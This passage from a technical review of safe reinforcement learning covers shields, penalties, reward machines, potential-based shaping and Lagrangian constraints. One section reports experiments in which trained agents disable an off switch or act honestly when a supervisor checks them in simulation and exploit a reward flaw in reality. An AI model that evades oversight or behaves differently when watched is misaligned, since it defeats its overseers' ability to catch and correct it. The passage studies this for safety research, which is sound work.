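where $a$ is the proposed action, $\tilde{a}$ is the executed one and $w$ is a weight. For the car, a proposed speed of 3 costs $4w$ and a proposed speed of 2 costs only $w$, so the agent again has a reason to slow down. A fixed punishment for every blocked action would not show it which way to go. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often led to better results than fixed penalties or none, and a 2025 study that confirmed this on real quadrotors.

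In their own A2C runs, the penalty helped a lot with the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly with the energy system. It slightly reduced performance in the navigation task, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles. The penalty changes what the agent optimizes, so an agent that should operate near the limit may stay too far from it.

### Does the agent plan around the shield?

An agent with a reason to avoid corrections can propose safer actions, but it might also stay away from places where the shield would intervene, or disable the shield if it can. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study which learning algorithms lead to such behaviour. They add one element to the MDP, the function

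$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which is the probability that the environment executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action MDP. It covers shields, human supervisors and damaged motors. For the courier, $P_A$ gives the road a probability of 1 whatever the policy is.

Without modifications, the common training objectives all lead to an optimal policy. With modifications, they can lead to different ones, as the depot example shows. The shield still blocks the ledge at the junction, and the nearby job still pays 8.5:

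- **Q-learning**, with a maximum over all actions, aims for the best policy in a world without the shield. The courier values the junction at 9, crosses the bridge and proposes the ledge.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the value of the next action that the policy proposes, and leads to the same behaviour.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the value of the next action that the environment executes. The courier expects to earn only 8 at the junction, so it takes the nearby job. If it ever reached the junction, it would still propose the ledge, because this objective accounts for future corrections but ignores the present one.
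- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. The courier takes the nearby job, and its proposal at the junction makes no difference to its reward.

Taking the maximum over all actions gives the agent no incentive to get around the shield, which is an advantage here, though it was a mistake when the aim was to earn as much as possible under the shield. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had earlier studied this kind of indifference in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), where interruptions temporarily replace the agent's policy with another one. According to Langlois and Everitt's summary, Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa ignored the interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa did not.

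Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but afterwards its actions are often random, which makes the goal harder to reach.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
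| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

A designer would presumably want "no" in both columns, and none of the algorithms achieved this. Each algorithm either accounts for changes to its actions from both the supervisor and the whisky, or accounts for neither. But the designer can sometimes choose how to record a change. If the training data for the whisky task contain the action the agent proposed instead of the one it carried out, drunkenness becomes part of how the environment works, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. So the choice of which action to credit also affects whether the agent plans around the shield.

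Another test shows how far an agent can adapt. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in both it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Exploiting the flaw earns a reward of 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, while honest work earns 0 and 2. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task, with a penalty of 3.

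In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa produced agents that chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa's agents chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy's agents earned the most reward by behaving honestly in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that got caught arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

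These results apply only partly to shields. The theorem that Q-learning converges to the policy for the unmodified world requires the environment to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who sometimes misses a dangerous action can meet this condition, but a shield that always blocks the ledge can't, even with random exploration, because it replaces the random proposals too. The courier's estimate for the ledge then stays at its arbitrary initial value instead of approaching 9, and the courier's behaviour at the depot depends on that initial value.

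### What happens without the shield?

An agent may need to work without its shield if the shield is slow, too strict or unavailable where the agent will be used. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent can learn enough from a shield to do without it. They trained deep Q-learning agents to play two-player *Snake*, in which a snake loses if it runs into its opponent or itself.

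Some of the agents had an "informed" shield. Whenever one of these agents entered a state where the shield blocked actions, it received a reward of −100 for every blocked action, including those it hadn't proposed. This removes one weakness of ordinary punishment, under which an agent learns nothing about actions it never proposes. The strict shields blocked any action with a collision risk above 1% over the next several steps, and the lenient one blocked only actions with a risk above 50%.

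All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one. The table shows the results for agents whose rewards encouraged them to take risks and cut off the opponent.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a shield |
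|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Strict | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Strict, with penalty | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Lenient, with penalty | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

When the agents were tested without a shield, the one trained without a shield did best. The penalty closed less than half the gap in wins between the strictly shielded agent and the unshielded one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty is hard to learn from because it applies to actions that might lead to a collision several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent is punished when it collides. A shielded agent may also lack practice escaping dangerous positions, since the shield mostly keeps it away from them.

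All four agents performed about equally well when they had a shield during the final games. So in *Snake*, having a shield during play mattered much more than having one during training. Where crashes in training are harmless, as in a simulator, a designer could train without a shield and add one afterwards.

Carr and colleagues removed the shield while the agents were still learning. They used six grid tasks in which the agent can't see the full state, and trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. After the first 1,000 episodes, they either switched the shield off at once or faded it out by gradually lowering the probability that it was active from 1 to 0. The fading let the agent occasionally experience what happened when it took a forbidden action.

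| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The 27 violations during learning make the agents look safer than they were, because the shield was still preventing some violations for part of that time. The 5 violations afterwards are better evidence that the agents had learned to act safely by themselves, although 5 is still too many if a single violation would be a disaster.

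Even agents whose shield was switched off suddenly were safer than agents that had never had one, which is the opposite of the result in *Snake*. One likely reason is that the *Snake* agents stopped learning once they lost their shield, while these agents had thousands of episodes to adjust. The grid tasks also offer little reward along the way, so agents without a shield often failed to find the goal. Agents that had found it under the shield already knew a good route when the shield was removed.

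In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) use the reverse order, starting without the shield and switching it on once the agent's model of the environment has stopped improving quickly. The shield relies on this model, which the agent learns as it trains, and an untrained model might label every state unsafe and stop all exploration. Delaying the shield leaves the agent unprotected at the start, when it knows least. The agent is also punished for each violation, including those that the shield only predicts, so the shield should have to intervene less often over time.

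Fading out a shield works only if the agent earns the most reward by following the rule. In most of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a violation costs the agent a lot of reward or ends the episode before it can earn any. The courier earns more on average by taking the ledge, so once a fading shield let it do so often enough, it would learn that the ledge is worth 9 and take it every time. To make the road the better choice without a shield, the designer would have to add a penalty of more than 10 for each crash, since a penalty of exactly 10 would make the ledge worth $0.9 \cdot 10 - 0.1 \cdot 10 = 8$, the same as the road.

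## How does logical guidance change learning, and does it keep the optimal policy?

Some kinds of guidance keep the optimal policy and others replace it. Only those that replace it can make an agent follow a rule that reduces its reward. The courier prefers the ledge because it is worth 9 and the road is worth 8. A hint that preserves this ranking may change how soon the courier settles on the ledge, but it won't make the road better. A penalty of more than 10 per crash does make the road better, because it changes what the courier is trying to maximize.

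### Rewards from an automaton

An automaton that tracks a rule can also output the rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a finite automaton that reads events from the environment and outputs the reward after each step. In the main example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot reaches the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot steps on a decoration, the machine stops without a reward.

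Reaching the office is worth 1 with coffee and 0 without it, so the robot has to see both its own position and the machine's state. The two together form the state of a product MDP, and any algorithm that finds the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP also finds it here. Because the machine defines the reward, the optimal policy is the one that earns the most reward from it. The robot stays off the decorations only because it would otherwise lose the reward of 1. A crash likewise ends the courier's delivery with 0 pay, yet the courier still prefers the ledge.

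The main benefit of a reward machine is faster learning. Suppose the robot wanders into the office before it has found any coffee. An ordinary learner only finds out that the office has no coffee. A learner that can read the reward machine can also work out what the same step would have earned in every other machine state. With coffee, the step would have earned 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues add these "counterfactual experiences" to the real one, so the robot learns the way to the office before it picks up any coffee. They prove that Q-learning with counterfactual experiences still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof is short because each counterfactual experience has the same transition probability as the real one.

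Another of their methods learns even faster in some tasks but can miss the optimal policy. It learns a separate skill for each transition of the machine, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses among the skills. Each skill is trained to complete its own transition as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one coffee station is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. The agent learns to go to the nearer station, so the trip takes 13 steps instead of 9.

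*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) applies automaton rewards to an agent that already has its own task. The name comes from the devices that restrict droids in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt has its own sensors and its own rules, written in a version of LTL for finite traces. It gives the agent an extra reward when a trace satisfies a rule, and it also gives the agent the current state of the rule's automaton. For example, a robot waiter may have no information about the guests' ages, while the bolt has that information and enforces the rule against serving alcohol to minors. The robot receives only the automaton's state and the extra reward from the bolt.

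De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the optimal policy for the sum of the two rewards using its own observations and the automaton's state. This policy follows the rules only as far as the extra reward makes it worthwhile. If a bolt gives the courier a bonus $b$ for each delivery without a crash, the ledge is worth $9 + 0.9b$ and the road $8 + b$. The road is better only if $b$ is more than 10, the same threshold as for a crash penalty.

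The bolt's designer therefore has to set the size of the bonus. De Giacomo and colleagues write that the bolt only needs to know the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards, but this isn't enough when violations are rare. If the ledge led to a crash on only one trip in a hundred, it would be worth 9.9, and the road would win only if

$$8 + b > 9.9 + 0.99b, \qquad \text{that is, } b > 190.$$

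The courier's rewards are about as large as before, but the bonus has to be 19 times larger. The required bonus depends on the probability of a crash, which the bolt has no access to.

Their experiments didn't test this kind of conflict. In the video game *Breakout*, the bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right, an order that still allows it to clear every brick. An agent that could move and shoot learned this in five minutes of training, while an agent that could only move took an hour. De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training always found a policy that obeyed the rules, though generally not the optimal one.

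A designer can avoid choosing numbers by having the automaton compare whole trajectories instead. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, rank pairs of trajectories by a score such as

$$w_s N_s - w_d\, d,$$

where $N_s$ is the number of subgoals the agent completed in the right order, $d$ is its distance from the next one, and $w_s$ is much larger than $w_d$. They then train a reward function that agrees with the rankings, and the agent learns from that. They prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal for the true objective if the rankings are consistent, the reward function is expressive enough and the agent explores sufficiently.

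A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how much worse one is than another, which matters when outcomes are random. Suppose an automaton ranks a delivery along the ledge above one along the road, and both above a crash. Rewards of 10, 8 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 8 and −20. If the courier has a 10% chance of crashing on the ledge and none on the road, the ledge is worth 9 on average with the first set of rewards and 7 with the second, while the road is worth 8 with both. The best route therefore depends on reward values that the ranking doesn't determine.

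### Hints that cancel out

Extra rewards for progress towards a goal can teach an agent not to reach it. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that receives 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle with a similar reward rode in circles around its starting point.

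The remedy is to take back the bonus when the agent loses its progress. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how promising it is, and adds to each step's reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. These changes cancel, so going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the hint.

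Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The easiest way to see why is to add up the shaped rewards over an episode of $N$ steps, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) \;-\; \Phi(s_0).$$

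The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The first state's potential is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice between policies. In a task without an end, the last state's term goes to zero as $N$ grows, because $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

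The proof that Klassen presents uses Q-values instead. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation for the best policy's Q-values gives

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

where $Q'$ is the Q-value with shaping. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The same identity holds for any other policy, which means that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any shaping reward without this form, there is an environment in which it changes the optimal policy.

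For the courier, a potential of $k$ at the start changes the ledge's return to $9-k$ and the road's to $8-k$. Both change by the same amount, so the ledge stays better for every $k$, and the hint doesn't favour either route during learning.

In a longer task, a hint can at least delay a bad habit. Suppose a trip along the ledge takes two steps, and the designer gives the state "on the ledge" a potential of −20. Stepping onto the ledge now lowers the courier's reward by 20, so after its first trip the courier may rate the ledge at −20 and avoid it. But the next step adds the 20 back whether or not the courier crashes, which raises the average reward for that step to 29. A courier that keeps exploring eventually learns that the ledge is worth $-20 + 29 = 9$.

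Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent without shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent with shaping if the potential is added to its initial Q-values. For a broad class of exploration methods, the two agents also behave identically. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate, and its effect fades with experience.

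### Why the potential must be zero at the end

In a task that ends, the term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ isn't automatically zero. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

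The courier can run into the same problem. A designer who wants to hint that crashes are bad might set the potential of "crashed" to −20 and leave the other potentials at 0. The ledge is then worth

$$0.9 \cdot 10 + 0.1 \cdot (0 - 20) = 7,$$

and the courier takes the road. This looks like shaping that has taught the courier the rule, but the courier never gets the 20 back, because no step follows a crash. The potential therefore acts as a penalty of 20 and changes the optimal policy. A potential of −5 would lower the ledge only to 8.5, and the courier would still prefer it. If a penalty is what the designer wants, there is nothing wrong with the result, but the theorem about optimal policies no longer applies.

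Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 in whatever state an episode ends. He had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward from the last step, but then the potentials of the states just before the end fail to cancel. The potential must also be 0 when an episode stops because of a time limit. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it and continue.

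### Shaping towards a temporal-logic task

Designers can attach potentials to the states of an automaton as well as the environment. An early example is a grid world from Ng, Harada and Russell's experiments, in which the agent must collect numbered flags in order. One of the potentials depends only on how many flags the agent has collected and rises with each one.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute such a potential from a reward machine. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any event happen, and calculate the value $v^*(u)$ of each machine state $u$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state "has coffee" is worth 1, "no coffee" is worth 0.9, and the final states are worth 0, as Grześ requires. They use $-v^*(u)$ as the potential and write that the minus sign encourages the robot to make progress, but by their own definitions it seems to do the opposite. With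 the minus sign, the agent earns 0.09 for each step it waits without coffee and 0.9 for breaking a decoration. With a plus sign, it would lose those amounts instead. The optimal policy is the same either way, but the plus sign seems to give better guidance, since Klassen recommends a potential that approximates the true value of each state.

In either version, the potential stays constant until the machine changes state, so the robot gets the same shaping reward for a step towards the coffee as for a step away from it. This hardly matters in a small office, but a robot arm that has to find, grasp and place a particular cube may never complete the first stage by chance.

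Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, therefore use potentials that depend on both the environment and the automaton. From the LTL rule's automaton they extract a sequence of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid. The potential is

$$\Phi = c_{\text{reach}}\;\rho_{\text{reach}} - c_{\text{avoid}}\;\rho_{\text{avoid}},$$

where each $\rho$ lies between −1 and 1 and measures how close the current state is to making a condition true. It is positive if the condition holds and negative if it doesn't. The constants $c_{\text{reach}}$ and $c_{\text{avoid}}$ set the strength of the two parts.

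To get $\rho$, the designer first supplies a rough measure $g$, such as minus the distance between the gripper and the cube. The program then rescales it:

$$\rho = \frac{g}{\kappa + |g|}.$$

At a distance of $\kappa$, $\rho$ is −0.5, and $\rho$ changes fastest close to the cube. The program adjusts $\kappa$ during training to match the agent's typical distance, so the hints start broad and become finer as the agent improves. It changes $\kappa$ only between episodes, because otherwise the potentials within an episode wouldn't cancel.

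Conditions that belong together need more care. Suppose the arm has to be holding the cube and have its gripper at a target position. The obvious measure takes the smaller of the two scores, but this score is highest when the gripper is halfway between the cube and the target, where it can achieve neither. Cloete and colleagues let the designer mark "holding the cube" as persistent, meaning that it usually stays true while the arm works on the other condition. The score then has two stages. If $h$ is the score for holding the cube and $p$ the score for the gripper's position, the combined score is

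$$\begin{cases} -\sigma + (1-\sigma)\,h & \text{if the arm isn't holding the cube} \\ \sigma\,p & \text{if it is holding the cube away from the target,} \end{cases}$$

with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a near miss at grasping ($h = -0.1$) scores −0.55, while holding the cube far from the target ($p = -0.9$) scores −0.45. Any state with the cube in hand therefore scores higher than any state without it.

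Cloete and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, with ten training runs each and 512 test episodes of at most 2,000 steps. In the robot-arm tasks, agents almost never succeeded without shaping, but with it they succeeded in 75.7% to 97.1% of episodes, depending on the task. In a task with two drones, agents with shaping reached success rates of 84.4% to 96.2%, while those without it were still far from finished learning. Shaping made little or no difference for a four-legged robot and in a grid world, where the agents could find the subgoals without help.

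These improvements are large, and the shaping almost certainly caused them, since nothing else differs in the comparison. But the agent's whole task here is to satisfy the rule. Unlike the courier, it has no other reward that could lead it to break the rule, so the designer wants to keep the optimal policy.

Shaping can do little to restrain an agent, even when part of the potential covers things to avoid. As the agent nears a forbidden zone, the potential falls, say to −0.9. Entering the zone ends the episode, and the program sets the final potential to 0 to keep the optimal policy unchanged. The step into the zone therefore earns a shaping reward of +0.9, which cancels the negative shaping rewards from the approach. Ultimately, only the task's own reward for obeying the rule can make the zone worth avoiding.

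### Penalties that adjust themselves

A fixed penalty for each violation is the simplest way to change the optimal policy, but its size has to match the environment. A penalty of 15 per crash keeps the courier off the original ledge and fails on the ledge with one crash in a hundred, where only a penalty above 190 is enough. Lagrangian methods, including the one that Zhang and colleagues call PPO-LTL, find a suitable size during training. They start from the constrained problem

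$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \leq d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ the expected cost of violations and $d$ the limit. They then combine reward and cost in a single quantity,

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

in which the multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. The agent adjusts its policy to increase this quantity. After each policy update, the algorithm sets

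$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big),$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is the measured cost and $\alpha$ a step size. With several rules, each has its own multiplier.

Suppose each crash counts as 1 toward a limit of 0, and the courier updates $\lambda$ after every delivery with $\alpha = 0.1$. Each crash raises $\lambda$ by 0.1, and because the limit is 0, $\lambda$ never falls. The road becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ passes 10, after about 100 crashes. On the ledge where one delivery in a hundred ends in a crash, $\lambda$ has to pass 190, which takes about 1,900 crashes and 190,000 deliveries. A larger step size would shorten this, but the method still has to observe violations before it can penalize them.

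A limit above 0 creates a different difficulty. If the courier may crash on 5% of deliveries, the best policy takes each route half the time. When $\lambda$ is just below 10, the courier's best choice is always the ledge, which causes too many crashes and pushes $\lambda$ up. When $\lambda$ is just above 10, its best choice is always the road, and $\lambda$ falls again. At exactly 10, both routes are worth the same, so nothing keeps the courier at an even split. Its crash rate may average 5% over training even though the final policy always takes the ledge.

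Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds how far their method's policy and multiplier are, on average, from a point where neither would change. Some terms in the bounds don't shrink with more training, and one of them contains the largest possible violation of the limit, so the theorem gives little assurance that the final policy respects the limit. It also doesn't show that the policy is the best one. The theorem assumes an upper bound on $\lambda$, and for the original courier, an upper bound below 10 would leave the ledge the better choice however long training continued.

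The PPO-LTL experiments used a small navigation task with coloured zones and CARLA, a driving simulator, with three training runs for each method. The strict and relaxed versions differ in their cost limits.

| Method | Reward, zones | Wall-hit rate, zones | Collision rate, driving | Share of route completed, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 | 3.7% | 0.262 | 0.013 |
| PPO with a mask | 10.14 | 6.0% | 0.408 | 0.010 |
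| PPO with a shield | 15.92 | 12.0% | 0.267 | 0.072 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL, strict | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.143 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.170 | 0.236 |

In the driving task, the strict version had the lowest collision rate, 45% below plain PPO's, and the relaxed version had the highest route completion. In the zones task, plain PPO hit the walls least often. PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest reward there, but Zhang and colleagues report that it incurred a large cost by ignoring the temporal rules.

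The evidence for the driving result is weak. The collision rates were 0.143 ± 0.110 for the strict version and 0.262 ± 0.115 for PPO, so the ranges overlap. Stricter limits didn't reliably reduce collisions. Limits of 0.001, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 led to collision rates of 0.229, 0.143, 0.273, 0.170 and 0.395, respectively. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rule against collisions and kept the others, the collision rate was 0.159, about the same as with the rule. The final multipliers were close to 0 in both tasks, so the penalties had almost no weight by the end of training.

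The comparison with shields is no more conclusive. A shield with a correct model would have kept the agent from hitting the walls, so the shield in this test must have lacked a correct model. PPO-LTL increased training time by only about 4% in the zones task and 1% in the driving task.

### Advice on actions

Rules can also recommend actions directly, without a change to the reward. Murari and colleagues use rules such as "if you carry a key of the same colour as a locked door, open the door". In their Product method, the factor that raises each recommended action's probability is

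$$1 + c\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $c$, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the designer trusts the rules and $\varepsilon_t$ falls to 0 during training. The reward stays the same throughout, so once the advice has faded, the agent is an ordinary PPO agent with its original optimal policy.

Even at its maximum of 2, the factor has little effect once the courier strongly prefers one route. If the network already gives the ledge a probability of 99%, advice to take the road raises the road's probability only from 1% to about 2%. The courier can therefore learn to go against the advice, even if the factor never shrinks.

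The other method, SymLoss, adds a loss term based on a reference policy that gives recommended actions a high probability. The term is a second copy of PPO's objective with this reference in place of the agent's previous policy. It stops raising an action's probability once that probability exceeds about 1.2 times the reference value. Suppose the rules recommend the road with 90% confidence, so the reference gives the ledge 10%. Once the network gives the ledge more than 12%, successful trips along it no longer count in the added term but crashes still do, so the term pushes the courier away from the ledge. If the term's weight is constant and large enough, the courier stays mostly on the road, although its reward hasn't changed. If the weight falls to 0, as in the standard version, this effect disappears.

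Murari and colleagues tested both methods with rules from easier versions of each task, so the rules were incomplete for the harder versions. They compared the methods with plain PPO and with an agent that received extra rewards from a reward machine.

- In *DoorKey*, the agent has to find a key, open the matching door and reach a goal. The rules came from an 8 × 8 grid with one key. In a 16 × 16 grid with four keys, only the Product method came close to the optimal return.
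- In *OfficeWorld*, the rules covered the delivery of coffee, and the harder task also required the agent to deliver mail. The Product method learned fastest at first but levelled off at a return slightly above 0.65. SymLoss started more slowly and ended with the highest return.
- In *WaterWorld*, the agent has to touch moving balls in a set order of colours. The rules covered one pair of colours, and the harder tasks had two or three. The Product method did best in both, with a return close to 0.6 for two pairs. SymLoss did worse than plain PPO with two pairs and was ineffective with three.

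So the Product method was better at getting the agent to its first successes, and SymLoss helped only when the agent could already find some by itself. The reward-machine agent did poorly and earned nothing in some *DoorKey* tasks, but this is weak evidence against reward machines. Its extra rewards included bonuses for following the advice and for making progress. Murari and colleagues don't describe these extra rewards as potential-based, so they may have changed the optimal policy. From the description, the agent also doesn't seem to have used counterfactual experiences.

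Murari and colleagues didn't test deliberately false rules. The closest they came to wrong advice was in *OfficeWorld*, where the coffee rules send the agent to the office as soon as it has coffee, even if it still needs the mail. This detour may explain why the Product method levelled off early, below the return that SymLoss achieved, even though the advice had faded by then and the reward didn't favour the detour.

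They also tried guidance that doesn't fade. With SymLoss, a large constant weight often suppressed early exploration and led to worse final policies. With the Product method, a small permanent bias helped in several of the hardest tasks but slightly reduced the final return in the easiest *OfficeWorld* task.

### Can the agent unlearn wrong advice?

Suppose a repair crew makes the ledge safe, so that it always gives a reward of 10, but the designer leaves the guidance against it in place. The way the guidance enters the learning process determines whether the courier can discover the improvement.

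| Guidance | Value of the ledge | Value of the road | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 15 for each crash | 10 | 8 | Ledge |
| Penalty of 15 for each trip along the ledge | −5 | 8 | Road |
| Lagrangian cost for each trip along the ledge, limit 0 | Below 8 once $\lambda$ passes 2 | 8 | Road |
| Potential of −20 on the ledge, 0 at the end | 10 | 8 | Ledge |
| Advice to take the road that fades to 0 | 10 | 8 | Ledge |

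The penalty for crashes causes no trouble because crashes no longer happen. But a penalty for using the ledge still applies on every trip along it, however safe the ledge has become. More experience can't correct this, because the courier earns more reward by taking the road under the modified reward function. The Lagrangian version has the same problem, since it raises the penalty until the courier obeys. So does a reward machine or a restraining bolt with a wrong rule and a large enough reward.

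Potential-based shaping and fading advice let the courier correct the mistake, but for the same reason they can't make it keep following a correct rule that lowers its reward. The courier also has to keep trying the ledge to correct the mistake. If early advice has trained its network to choose the road 99.9% of the time, it tries the ledge only about once in a thousand deliveries, and training may end before it learns that the ledge is safe.

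## What can guidance guarantee about satisfying a rule?

Guidance can guarantee that the policy with the highest return is also the policy most likely to satisfy an LTL rule, provided that the agent's whole reward comes from a suitable automaton and the discounting suits the environment. This guarantee covers only the policy the agent would reach with unlimited training. For most rules, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a fixed amount of training, and guidance does not stop the agent from breaking the rule while it learns.

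### Rewards for satisfying the rule

The courier's only reward now comes from satisfying the rule, so it has no other goal to weigh against the rule. In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) translate an LTL rule into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment to form a product MDP, and run Q-learning on rewards that the automaton generates.

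These methods use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that passes through certain marked states infinitely often. A fully deterministic Büchi automaton can't express every LTL rule. For "eventually stay on green forever", for example, it would have to recognize the last step that isn't green, which no finite observation can identify. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton solves this by making a guess and then behaving deterministically. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "eventually reach red, or eventually stay on green forever". At the start, the automaton can jump to a state where it waits for red or to one where anything other than green means failure. The agent chooses the jump as an extra action and loses the reward if the guess is wrong.

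Some rules have several sets of marked states, and a run has to visit each set infinitely often. Hasanbeig and colleagues keep a list of the sets that the agent still has to visit. When the agent enters a set on the list, it earns a fixed positive reward and that set is removed. The list resets once the agent has visited every set. All other steps earn 0. A run that satisfies the rule therefore earns infinitely many positive rewards, while any other run earns only finitely many.

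They state two theorems. The first is that if some policy satisfies the rule, the policy with the highest return does too. This guarantee is weak because they count a policy as satisfying the rule if it does so with any probability above 0, so even the ledge qualifies. The second, stronger theorem is that the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the rule.

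In experiments by Hasanbeig and colleagues, a robot learned to reach targets on slippery 40 × 40 grids while avoiding unsafe areas. In a difficult *Pac-Man* position, their method found a stable winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning won only occasionally. For two of the grids, they also estimated the highest probability with which any policy could satisfy the rule, and their estimates matched those of a standard verification tool. But they calculated these estimates without using the learned policy, so the match doesn't show that the policy reached that probability.

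### How discounting favours the ledge

The theorems from 2018 put no condition on the discount factor, and the courier provides a counterexample. Suppose the rule is "eventually delivered" and arrival earns a reward of 1, discounted once for each step taken. The ledge takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9. The road takes five steps and always succeeds. Their values are

$$V(\mathit{ledge}) = 0.9\,\gamma, \qquad V(\mathit{road}) = \gamma^5.$$

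With $\gamma = 0.9$, which Hasanbeig and colleagues used in their experiments, the ledge has a value of 0.81 and the road 0.59, so the courier takes the riskier route. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are 0.89 and 0.95, and it takes the road. The two values are equal when $\gamma^4 = 0.9$, or $\gamma \approx 0.974$. If the courier also earned a reward at every step after arrival, both values would grow by the same factor, so its choice would still change at the same $\gamma$.

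The theorem would hold if every policy's return were the same multiple of its probability of success. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that multiple is 0.9 for the ledge and 0.59 for the road, because the road's reward comes later. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), a later account of the method, adds the missing condition by assuming in its proofs a well-chosen discount factor, which may vary from state to state.

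A designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell which constant discount factor is high enough. If the ledge caused a crash on only one trip in a thousand, the switch would come at a discount factor of about 0.99975. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. For rules such as "eventually delivered", they describe an environment in which no choice of rewards and discount factor works for all transition probabilities.

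The courier can illustrate the proof. Suppose the road has a gate that opens with a small probability at each step. A courier that waits there eventually delivers with probability 1. But if the gate opens rarely enough, waiting earns less discounted reward than taking a slightly risky ledge. Adding a reward for waiting doesn't solve this, because the same reward could keep the courier waiting at a gate that never opens. The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so a more elaborate reward machine wouldn't help.

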